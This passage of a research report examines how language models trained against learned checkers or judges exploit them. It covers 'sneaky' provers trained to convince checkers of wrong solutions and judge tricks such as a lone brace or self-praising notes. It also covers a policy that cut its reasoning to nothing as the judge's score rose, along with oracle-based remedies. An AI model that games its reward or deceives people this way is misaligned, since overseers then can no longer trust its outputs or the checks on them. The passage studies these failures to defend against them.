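The method uses correctness labels from an answer key twice. First, the checker learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Then the provers train against the checker. A prover is rewarded for convincing the checker of a correct solution in the helpful role, or a wrong one in the sneaky role. In the next round, a fresh checker also trains on solutions from earlier provers, so it learns from the tricks that worked before.

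The checkers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against each checker, and the attackers generally needed more steps to succeed in later rounds. After the first round, a checker with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack of 8,000 steps.

The checker can be too small or too large. Training became unstable when the checker had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A checker as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

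The checker might also learn to judge solutions by their style instead of their mathematics if style reveals which ones are sneaky. In the first round, a tiny classifier could eventually tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by their style. By the last round, its accuracy was close to chance.

The main goal was to make solutions easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

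The contractors also got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so learning or fatigue may have affected it. If the result is right, the game produces both a model that is easy to check and a model that is good at deceiving people.

This training makes the helpful prover less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved roughly 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee propose dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the checker can follow, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator again tries to fool the checker, and it sees the correct answer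 so that it can avoid giving it.

On 1,024 new problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. That gap is much wider than in the original study, and Kim and Lee suggest this may be partly because their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution.

The translator can easily keep the solver's accuracy because it is rewarded for repeating the solver's answers. The 43% of answers that are wrong stay wrong, and the method is useful only if the checker rejects them, which the accuracy figures don't measure. Kim and Lee also ran no test with people, so we don't know whether the translated solutions are easier for a person to check. Both versions of the game need an answer key throughout training.

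### Remedies that need an oracle

The most direct remedy is to retrain the checker on the policy's current outputs. Kirchner and colleagues tested a version without roles, in which they trained the policy on the checker's score alone until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added its solutions, labeled using the answer key, to the next checker's training data and started again. The policy generally took longer to break each new checker. Kimi K2's developers similarly keep updating its critic on problems with verifiable rewards.

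Someone has to label the new answers, though. If the old checker labels them, it marks the answers that fool it as correct, and the new checker learns to accept them. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier reduced the need for experts, but an answer still gets the wrong label if it contains an error that neither the checker nor the meta-verifier detects.

Labeling every answer may not be necessary. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers for correctness and changed the training update to make the audited errors less likely. They removed the part of this change that would have affected the acceptance rate, because fewer accepted errors at the same acceptance rate means more correct answers. The method reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

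Reviewing a quarter of the accepted answers probably helped more in that task than it would elsewhere, because the errors were all of one kind. It is also still a lot of work, since each step has 256 answers and nearly all are accepted, so experts would have to review about 60 per step.

*RLAC* (2025) uses the oracle more sparingly. A critic reads the policy's answer and names one likely fault, and an external validator checks only that. For a short biography, the critic might flag the date of birth, and the validator looks it up in Wikipedia. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new faults as the policy fixes old ones.

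*RLAC* raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. The saving was larger in programming, where the critic proposes test cases. *RLAC* ran 192,000 tests in training and did slightly better on average than an ordinary method that ran 7.86 million, although *RLAC* also used fewer problems.

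Further experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model show which parts matter:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic trained along with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator replaced with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic has the best percentage only because the policy learned to state fewer facts. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. When the validator's verdicts were random, the policy ended up slightly worse than it started, so the critic is useful only if the validator is reliable.

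*RLAC* may still partly work on tasks that have no overall oracle, because the validator has to settle only one narrow question at a time. For example, a critic of a clinical-trial plan could object that a cited study never tested the proposed dose, which anyone can look up. But no validator can settle an objection that the trial should measure quality of life instead of survival. A policy trained this way would improve on the faults that can be checked, and nothing would stop it from getting worse on the others.

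### What is left without an oracle

A developer with no oracle can test for some tricks before training. A lone brace is never a good answer, so the developer needs no ground truth to measure how often the judge accepts one. The same is true of invented rules and of notes praising the response. But the developer has to think of the trick first, and the judges in the March 2026 study already had instructions against tricks seen in earlier trials.

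Some rewards can also be designed to be harder to exploit. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI trained a model against a learned judge that had no access to the model's hidden reasoning. A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score went up. A bonus for staying near a target length still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on a mathematics contest by more than 25 points. The company kept a version that gives no bonus and penalizes only reasoning beyond a generous limit.

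Training against the judge raised the model's score on a programming benchmark by 13.2 points, but it also changed how the model answered. When a question called for a few words copied from a text, the model now put them in a sentence, and its scores on such questions fell by 24 to 38 points. To fix this, Raj and colleagues used on-policy distillation, with the model from before this training as the teacher.

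The repair recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks and kept about three quarters of the gains in programming and mathematics. It needed no oracle, and its prompts included none of the damaged tasks. But the developers knew what to repair only because those tasks had answer keys. The repair makes the newer model behave more like the older one in general, even in some areas where training with the judge had improved it. Without a benchmark, a developer cannot tell whether the repair has removed a trick or a real improvement.
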